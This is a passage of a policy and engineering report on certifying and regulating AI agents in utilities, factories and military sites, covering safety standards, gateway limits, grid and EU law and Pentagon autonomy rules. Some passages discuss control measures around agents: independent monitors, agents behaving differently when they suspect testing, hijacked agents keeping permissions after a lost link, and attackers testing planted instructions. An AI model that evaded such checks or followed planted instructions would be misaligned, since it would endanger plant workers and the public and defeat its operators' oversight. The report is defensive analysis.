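A second scale classifies the technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I AI using existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. The report places deep-learning models mostly in Class II or III, and a large language model probably belongs in Class III. The class doesn't matter at level D, because existing ways of reducing risk are enough. A Class III system has no recognised route to approval at any other level.

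The distinction between levels C and D therefore matters a lot, and it is easy to draw it wherever is convenient. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel. Operators can then act before the gas reaches a flammable concentration, which triggers an independent emergency shutdown whatever the AI predicts. The paper classifies the system as level D. But the system is meant to make shutdowns less frequent, and TR 5469's example of level C is a technique that raises or lowers the demands on a safety system, so level C looks like the better fit. For this statistical model, level C may only mean more work, but for an adviser built on a language model, it could mean that no accepted method exists.

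Requirements are being developed in a series called TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as setting requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard AI systems, and for AI that helps develop safety functions. Engineers are to use it alongside existing standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series also covers, in general terms, how security threats can affect safety. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as under development.

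Security standards are further along. The European standards body ETSI adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. Its 13 principles cover design through disposal and include human responsibility, testing and monitoring of behaviour. A companion document explains how to assess conformity. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls EN 304 223 the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the AI life cycle. The standard is for cybersecurity, so an agent could meet every requirement and still recommend a pump setting that drains a tank.

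In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC found that international AI standards are broadly aligned with IT environments, and that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. ETSI adopted its standard five days after they published, but this doesn't overturn their finding, because their list of leading documents already included an earlier version. Until TS 22440 appears, a plant owner has to combine a safety standard that doesn't cover AI with a security standard that doesn't cover physical safety. The safety case is the natural place to do this.

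### Certifying the agent or the limits around it

An owner who can't certify an agent may still be able to certify the safeguards around it. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) takes this approach for cars. A separate monitor checks the AI's output against formal rules and puts the car into a safe state when the output breaks them. The safety case then depends on the monitor, and it holds even if the AI fails without any sign.

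Checking a gateway rule is attractive mostly because the rule can have few enough possible inputs to test them all, whereas nobody can check every contractor's report that an agent might read. Suppose a rule depends on which of three pumps a command names, the requested speed in whole revolutions per minute up to 3,000, and the tank depth in whole centimetres up to 620. That makes 3 × 3,001 × 621, or about 5.6 million combinations, and a computer can check every one in minutes.

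A small program may also have no faults at all. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) builds a theory of certification on that possibility. If P₀ is the probability that the software is free of faults, and q is the chance that faulty software fails on any one demand, then

chance of surviving n demands = P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ⁿ

If engineers are justifiably 95 per cent sure that the gateway rule is fault-free, it has at least a 95 per cent chance of handling any number of demands without failure. The probability that an agent is fault-free is effectively zero. If each of its recommendations has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the agent has about a 2.6 per cent chance of getting through a year of 3,650 recommendations without one.

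Certified limits also remain valid after a model update, because the evidence for them does not depend on the model. The gateway works the same way whether or not the agent suspects it is being tested.

The approach has drawbacks. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict an AI system so tightly that it merely imitates the limiter, in which case the utility could save money by using the limiter alone. Limits on single commands also work poorly where the plant responds slowly. It may be impossible to stop the outflow by the time a tank is down to 3 metres, so the rule has to act on the predicted level. Finally, the limits protect only against hazards that somebody wrote down, so the specification problem remains.

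Some agents produce few outputs that a rule can bound. For example, no range check will catch an agent that gives an operator the wrong cause for an alarm. Evidence that these agents are safe enough has to come from testing them together with the people who use them, and it will be weaker.

For agents that send or recommend numbers, it makes sense to certify the limits on those numbers and test the agent. The tests matter to the safety case because they estimate how often the limits will be needed, and a protective function that is good enough if it is needed once a year may not be good enough if it is needed once a week.

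## How duties differ for utilities, factories and military sites

How tight an agent's limits should be, who sets them and who may see the evidence all depend on the site. Suppose three agents send the same request, "raise output from 80 to 95 per cent of rated power". The first works in a power company's control centre, and its request is for a 100-megawatt (MW) generator. The second works in a car-parts factory, and its request is for the drives of a robot arm. The third helps run an air base's power plant during a regional blackout.

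| | Utility | Factory | Military site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | A whole region loses power or gets unsafe water | A machine kills a worker, or a chemical plant harms its neighbours | A mission fails, or a weapon hits the wrong people |
| Tolerance for downtime | Almost none | Stopping is usually safe but expensive | Depends on which missions need the equipment that day |
| Who may order an action | Authorised operators, and on the grid also the network's operators | Trained staff, within limits set by the machine's maker and installer | Commanders and the people they delegate to |
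| Who may inspect the records | The regulator and its auditors | Safety authorities on request | People with a clearance and a need to know |
| Main binding rules | NERC CIP in North America, NIS2 in the EU | Machinery law and workplace-safety law | Internal directives, contracts and the law of war |

### The generator in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and regulators in the United States and most of Canada make them mandatory. Its cybersecurity standards are called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP). An American company that violates them can be fined more than $1 million a day.

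NERC's standards don't apply to waterworks. A 2018 US law requires a water system that serves more than 3,300 people to assess its risks, including those to its control systems, and to prepare an emergency plan. Unlike NERC's standards, the law doesn't prescribe detailed controls, so the water utility in the earlier examples would have far fewer binding duties than a power company of the same size.

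Even on the grid, duties depend on how much power a facility generates or controls. A single 100 MW generator usually counts as low-impact and has only a short list of requirements. A control centre that runs 1,500 MW or more of generation counts as at least medium-impact.

The company must then authorise each person's access according to need, and withdraw remote access within 24 hours when somebody leaves. Interactive remote access must go through an intermediate computer and requires more than one proof of identity. But NERC has long defined interactive remote access as something a person starts, and excludes communication between systems. An agent that connects on its own schedule is arguably excluded too, so it may not need the second proof of identity that a technician doing the same job would. The company still has to justify every connection it allows into the protected network and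 block the rest.

The logging rules are also designed around people and intruders. CIP requires records of logins, failed attempts and detected malicious software, and control centres in this category must keep them for at least 90 days. It doesn't require a record of what an agent had read before it asked for 95 per cent, so a company could pass a CIP audit and still be unable to explain the change.

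Software changes need authorisation if they alter a recorded baseline of installed programs and their versions, open network ports and security patches. Installing a new version of the agent's program on the company's server would need authorisation. But the baseline may not change if the vendor replaces the model on its own computers or an engineer rewrites the agent's instructions.

Most requirements for human control of the generator are in other NERC standards. An "operating instruction" is a command from operating personnel. When one person gives one to another by voice, the receiver repeats it and the sender confirms that the repetition is correct. A generator's operator must obey the transmission operator unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

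For decades, grid operators have used automatic generation control, which adjusts generators every few seconds without human approval, so NERC's rules don't require a person to approve each setting, such as the move from 80 to 95 per cent. The rules work well for automatic control because engineers wrote and tuned a fixed formula, but they would give much weaker protection if a company replaced the formula with an agent. One mistaken 15 MW increase hardly matters on a large grid, but an agent that makes the same mistake with 20 generators adds 300 MW at once.

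### The generator in Europe

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers energy, drinking water, wastewater and some manufacturing, generally for organisations with at least 50 employees. It applies through national laws, which member states were supposed to adopt by October 2024, though many were late.

NIS2 requires access control policies, supply chain security and, "where appropriate", multi-factor authentication. Its list of measures doesn't name logging, but companies need logs to meet the reporting deadlines. A company has 24 hours to send an early warning of a significant incident, 72 hours to send a fuller notification, and a month after that to send a final report. The early warning must indicate whether the company suspects a malicious act. If the agent's request for 95 per cent damaged the generator, the company would have a day to decide whether it suspected that somebody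 had planted the figure.

NIS2 requires board-level managers to approve and supervise security measures, and they can be personally liable, but the directive doesn't require a person to watch an agent's commands. Amendments to NIS2 were still under negotiation when *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, described the 2026 changes to European AI law.

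The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The developer must manage risks, document the design and build in automatic logging. The company that uses the system must keep the logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override it and stop it. The Act doesn't require them to approve every action, so supervision with a stop button can satisfy it.

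None of this applied to high-risk systems in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the duties:

- from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure
- from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products.

The regulation blames late standards and late national authorities for the delay.

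An agent already on the market may be exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. If the developer lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model, and the duties begin only when the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may include those sold to some publicly owned waterworks. An agent that gets a new AI model every few months seems unlikely to keep this exemption, but the regulation doesn't specify whether a new AI model is a significant design change, and the developer would have reason to argue that it isn't.

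### Whether the generator's agent is high-risk at all

The 2026 regulation also changed what counts as a safety component. A system qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. Otherwise, it does not qualify if companies use it solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience.

The agent that requests 95 per cent may be intended only to sell more electricity when prices are high. Its developer could call that optimisation, and the regulation's introduction lets the developer determine the intended purpose. A regulator could reply that an agent able to overload a generator endangers people when it fails. The regulator has the better argument based on the text, because the rule about dangerous failures overrides the one about optimisation.

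The case is harder when a fixed relay disconnects the generator before any setting can do harm, because the developer can then say that the agent's failure endangers nobody. If regulators accept this, companies will have a strong and welcome incentive to install independent limits, but the logging and oversight duties will no longer apply at the sites that depend most on one relay working. The wording doesn't say whether to judge the agent with or without its protection. Until there is guidance, judging it without protection seems safer, because owners sometimes bypass relays for maintenance.

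The Act also exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, for example because the AI does a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exemption may cover an agent that only drafts proposals. But a proposal that an operator accepts in one click influences the generator nearly as much as a command, so it is somewhat doubtful that drafting it is only "preparatory".

### The robot arm

In the factory, stopping is the safe response to nearly any doubt, because a stationary robot costs money but rarely hurts anyone. Stopping is not safe in all factories, since a glass furnace that cools down may never recover and a chemical reactor can overheat without stirring. Speeding up a robot arm is riskier because a faster arm carries more energy. If its top speed rises in the same proportion as the request, from 80 to 95, its kinetic energy is multiplied by (95 ÷ 80)², or about 1.41.

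It also takes longer to stop. Engineers often protect the area around a robot with a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm when a person breaks one. A standard formula gives the minimum distance between curtain and danger:

S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, usually 1.6 metres a second for somebody walking, T is the total time to stop the machine, and C allows for how far a hand could reach before the curtain detects it. If the new setting raises T from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds, the required distance, leaving C aside, rises from 0.8 to 0.96 metres. The curtain is now 16 centimetres too close, but it still works normally and no alarm sounds.

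The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers the duties of the robot's maker in part 1 and those of the integrator who installs it in a particular cell in part 2. It describes safety functions in more detail than the 2011 edition, includes the earlier guidance on robots that share space with people, and adds cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety. The integrator assesses the whole application, including the part the robot holds, because the same arm is more dangerous holding a blade than a sponge.

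The agent's 95 per cent setting is therefore acceptable only if the integrator assessed the cell at that setting. If the assessment only went up to 80 per cent, somebody has to repeat it, and perhaps move the curtain, before the controller accepts the command. The agent should never be able to write to the safety settings that enforce the limit.

ISO 10218 is voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to it. The United States has adopted it as a national standard, but the federal workplace-safety regulator has no rule specific to robots and relies on general duties. Europe has a binding law in addition to the standard.

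### Machines whose software changes after sale

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, explains that lawmakers corrected the regulation's application date from 14 to 20 January 2027.

The regulation covers the robot's connections as well as its moving parts. Connecting the machine to another device, such as a laptop or an agent's server, must not create a hazardous situation. The machine must be able to show which safety-relevant software it is running, and must collect evidence when somebody changes that software. An outside body must assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning before they are sold. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a model that stops learning after its developer has trained it.

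A physical or digital change to a machine after sale counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires significant new protective measures, such as an added guard that forces changes to the safety control system. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the part of the machine it affects, or for the whole machine if all of it is affected.

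Moving the light curtain 16 centimetres would probably not meet that test, but adding a laser scanner and rewriting the safety program so that the arm could run at 95 per cent probably would. A factory that made the second change because an agent suggested it to save a few seconds per part could then become the legal manufacturer of its own robot.

An update that the manufacturer planned does not count as a substantial modification, so a manufacturer could abuse this exemption by announcing that its model will improve every month. The regulation limits such abuse by requiring the original risk assessment to cover hazards from the machine's intended evolution. A manufacturer can do this for a model that adjusts a few numbers within a range, but it can hardly describe in advance how a language model will behave next year. For a language model, "planned" ought to mean that the manufacturer set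 fixed limits in advance that hold for any version.

The rules on records are strict compared with those for the grid:

| Rule | What it covers | Minimum time to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP, for the control centre above | Logins, failed attempts, malicious software | 90 days |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | 6 months |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety decisions by self-evolving systems | 1 year |
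| Machinery Regulation | Interventions, and versions of safety software loaded after sale | 5 years |

If a worn part fails four months after a bad command, the power company may have lawfully deleted its login records by then, but the factory must still know which safety software was running. Authorities can request the factory machine's data only to check that the machine complies with the law, so a worker who wants to know why an arm moved may need another legal route to find out.

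AI rules for machinery have a separate timetable. The 2026 amendments removed machines from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer should therefore not, in principle, have to assess a safety component under one law and the complete machine under the other. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. For about a year and a half, new machines will have to meet the Machinery Regulation without those additions. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that product law gives relief from the AI Act only where the Commission expressly provides for it, so an owner shouldn't assume that relief applies.

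If a factory buys an agent separately and the agent has no safety function, the robot's maker will not have assessed it and the AI Act may not treat it as high-risk. The duty to keep workers safe from it then falls mostly on the employer.

### The air base's power plant

During the blackout, the base has one 10 MW plant running at 8 MW, but demand on the base is 9.5 MW. Granting the agent's request would meet all of that demand. If the operator refuses, someone has to disconnect 1.5 MW of load.

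When power is short, a town's utility would try to spread the loss fairly, while a military base ranks its missions and would supply an air-defence radar before housing. US law sets a target for power availability for critical missions but not for recreational facilities. By the end of the 2030 fiscal year, power for critical missions must be available at least 99.9 per cent of the time at each base, which allows less than nine hours of interruption a year.

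Commanders may also accept risks that a utility's engineer would refuse, such as running a generator beyond its safe limits for an hour because aircraft are on their way. Some military equipment has a "battle short", a switch that overrides protective shutdowns in combat. Permission to operate that switch would be among the most dangerous an agent could have, and attackers would probably look for it early. A person should have to operate the switch by hand, and the record should include their name and reason. The agent can still calculate how long the generator is likely to survive.

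Military law does not always govern a plant on a military base. Private companies own and run the utilities at many American bases under long contracts, so the agent making a request may belong to a contractor. The contract then has to specify whether the base commander can stop that agent, and how quickly.

In November 2025, the Pentagon issued zero trust guidance for OT, which covers the control systems themselves. The guidance lists 105 activities, 84 for a basic "target" level and 21 for an advanced one. It separates an operational layer of servers and workstations from a process-control layer of PLCs and sensors, because a measure that protects the operational layer can stop the process-control layer from working. At the base, the agent's server belongs in the operational layer, with full identity checks and monitoring, and the generator's PLC belongs in the process-control layer, behind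 a gateway.

One advantage of the Pentagon's zero trust programme over NERC's approach is that it also gives identities to "non-person entities", meaning devices and software, so an agent has an obvious place in it. But the programme's designers did not have in mind agents that persuade one another.

Foreign states target these utilities in particular. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so it could disrupt them in a crisis. An intruder that patient can obtain a model similar to the utility's agent, test thousands of planted instructions on its own systems, and wait to use the most effective one during a blackout.

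### Cut off from headquarters

A military base must expect an enemy to cut its connections when it needs them most. If an agent's model runs in a distant data centre, the agent then stops working and the plant falls back on its PLCs. An agent whose model runs on the base can keep working, but headquarters can't withdraw its permissions until the connection returns.

Suppose each grant lasts eight hours and the link fails one hour after the agent receives one. A hijacked agent would keep its authority for up to seven more hours. Grants of 30 minutes would reduce that to half an hour at most, but an agent that hasn't been hijacked would lose its permissions just as fast. A base can avoid both problems by having someone on site who can renew or cancel a grant without the link. The American services already hold "black start" exercises, in which they disconnect a base from the public grid to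 see what fails. These exercises are a good time to test whether the duty officer knows how to renew or cancel a grant locally.

Vendors create a similar dependency. A civilian owner may want the vendor to be able to shut off a model that the vendor knows is compromised. The US president signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises one provision as using contracts to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. This protects an operation if a vendor changes its mind, but it also means the military needs its own ways to detect that a model has gone wrong and to shut it off.

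### Need to know, for agents and auditors

On a classified network, a reader needs both a clearance and a work-related reason to see a document, a requirement known as need-to-know. Need-to-know exists to limit the combining of documents, but an agent is useful largely because it combines many of them.

A classic security model puts the difficulty precisely. A program may read only information at or below its own level, and may write only at or above it, so that secrets never flow down. For an agent that retains what it reads, the level of a message has to be at least that of the most secret thing behind it:

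level of message ≥ highest level among its inputs

Suppose the base's agent reads a secret flight schedule and asks for 95 per cent output at 03:00. The request is now secret too, but the generator's PLC sits on an unclassified network. A guard device between the networks must check the request before releasing it, which is another reason to send a fixed form instead of prose. An observer could still learn something about the schedule from the number in the form, or from the generator itself, because anyone with a thermal camera can see that the plant runs harder before each flight. The base could obscure this pattern by also raising output on some nights without flights, but that would use more fuel.

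The audit trail is classified at the same levels. If the full text behind a command includes a secret schedule, the log is secret, and the civilian engineer who investigates a burnt-out generator may not be allowed to read why the agent wanted more power. It helps to keep the short record of each command separate from the full text, as the water utility could. The engineer can then read the short record, but has to rely on a cleared auditor to read the full text and confirm that it authorised the command.

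When several agents work in separate compartments, each auditor may see only one step, which looks reasonable, and nobody may notice that the steps together are not. A small team with access to every compartment could follow the whole sequence, but its members and files would be attractive targets for spies.

AI may soon assign the labels. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the department wants to move away from outdated procedures that its memo describes as "endangering" its mission. The complaint may be justified, as people also mislabel documents, but access rules depend on labels. If the system set too low a level on one document in 1,000, the wrong agents could read 1,000 of every million documents, and access checks would not detect the errors.

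### When the request concerns a weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It doesn't cover the power-plant agent, because it excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons.

Suppose the extra 15 per cent is for a laser that shoots down drones. The directive then applies, and its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That does not mean that a person approves every shot. How much the department has to review depends on what the laser does:

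- If a person selects each target, the system is semi-autonomous and needs no special senior review.
- If the laser selects targets itself while an operator supervises, it is also exempt when it defends a base against sudden or massed attacks and fires only at objects such as drones.
- If it could select people as targets by itself, three senior officials must approve it before development, and again before troops receive it.

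The review must be repeated if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. This is stricter than the civilian rules in one respect, because a change in expected enemy countermeasures can be enough to require a new review, whereas the Machinery Regulation applies this kind of test to changes in the machine. Testing must also assume "adaptive adversaries".

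If a weapon loses communications, the directive requires it to finish its task within the time and area its commander intended, or else to break off or seek an operator's input. Without a link it can't reach an operator, so it may continue inside those limits but must break off outside them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, explains why the temptation to loosen such limits is strong. Most drones in Ukraine depend on a continuous link to an operator and become useless when jamming cuts it. A rule that always stopped a weapon when it lost its link would protect bystanders, but it would also let an enemy stop the weapon by jamming.

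The directive calls for technology that "relevant personnel" can audit and for the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The criticism is fair about the lack of detail, though the directive does require realistic testing and guidance on it from the department's AI chief. The department can also rewrite the directive, since it is an internal order, and can waive the senior review when a military need is urgent.

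The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to rewrite the January 2023 text, and requires a review every year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that AI systems in use must be controllable and preserve accountability under the chain of command. No new text seems to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 version is the one to go by. A US Senate committee wants to put the phrase about human judgment into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would make it harder for a later secretary to drop the phrase.

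Allies describe the human role in different words. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, contrasts the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight". "Oversight" suggests watching a system, while "judgment", the word in the American phrase, suggests deciding something. A designer can't work out from either phrase how many seconds an operator needs.

In November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start work on international rules for autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules will be legally binding.

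### Software that directs weapons

CSIS wants the new directive to cover any agent that can select and engage targets, including software that only commands other systems. In its view, strike decisions are increasingly made by programs that combine sensor data and assign targets, while reviewers still focus on the drone.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* is more cautious and favours an update. This has some merit, because the existing definition depends on whether an operator intervenes, and a reviewer could already apply it to software. CSIS's proposal to include any agent whose actions can lead to destruction might cover the base's power agent, which decides whether the laser has electricity. Reviewing every such agent as a weapon would overwhelm the three officials, but leaving them all out would let an agent that never picks a target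 decide which targets the base can defend against. A workable test might be whether the agent's output changes who or what gets hit without a person choosing it.

The question is urgent because the Pentagon made repeated announcements about AI agents in 2026. Its AI strategy in January included a project called Agent Network, for agents in battle management from planning to the strike itself, and another for agents in office work. In March it made Maven Smart System, software for intelligence and targeting, a formal programme. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on guidance that took effect on 8 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo issued two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

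These announcements show intent and, in Maven's case, actual use. They contain almost nothing about what the agents may do without a person, which an outsider would need to know to judge them. The department also wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and Arms Control Today calls the measures the department took against the company in early 2026 coercive. Whatever the merits of that dispute, a military buyer can't count a model's built-in refusals in its safety case if its contracts require the supplier to remove them.

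### What binds and what doesn't

| Rule | Force in December 2026 | What it has for agents |
|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP | Binding on much of the North American grid | Nothing specific |
| NIS2 | Binding through national law | Nothing specific |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Covers an agent if it is a safety component |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Covers self-evolving safety software and remote connections |
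| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it | Nothing specific |
| Joint agency guidance on agents | Voluntary | Detailed advice, including on delegation |
| Pentagon zero trust for OT | Internal to the department | Identities for software |
| Directive 3000.09 | Internal to the department | Covers an agent if it is part of a weapon |

The most detailed advice on agents is therefore voluntary. The 2026 European regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that describes which technologies an assessment body is competent to check. Courts and insurers may still treat voluntary documents as evidence of what a careful owner would have done.

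### One agent instructing another

Suppose the grid operator's agent tells the power company's agent to run a generator at 95 per cent of capacity, and the generator fails. Both companies followed every rule above, but each blames the other for the failure.

NERC's duty to follow operating instructions applies to commands from operating personnel. An agent isn't personnel, so the power company might not have had to obey its message. If the message counts as ordinary communication between systems, the standards protect the network it travels over but don't cover whether the sender was authorized to send it.

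The AI Act comes closer, because it requires the developer of a high-risk system and any supplier whose AI or tools go into it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. Since the 2026 changes, a breach can lead to a fine. This rule covers agents that one company builds into another's product, but the grid operator's agent only sends messages to the power company's system and isn't part of it.

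The Machinery Regulation probably has the most useful rule, because it applies whatever the source of an instruction. A connected device must not lead the machine into a hazardous situation, so the robot's maker has to design for a bad instruction from an agent just as for one from a laptop. This protects people near the machine, but it doesn't determine whether one agent had any right to instruct another or which person is responsible for the instruction. A military chain of command always formally assigns that responsibility, since Small Wars Journal describes commanders at every level as personally accountable. But an officer may find it hard to meet that responsibility if their agent acted on a message from another unit's agent, in a compartment the officer can't read.

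None of these rules defines how much of an agent's authority carries over when it passes a task to another agent. For now, the two companies involved have to specify in their contract which settings the other side's agent may change, by how much and for how long, and name a person at the sending company who can be reached at any hour to confirm a change.
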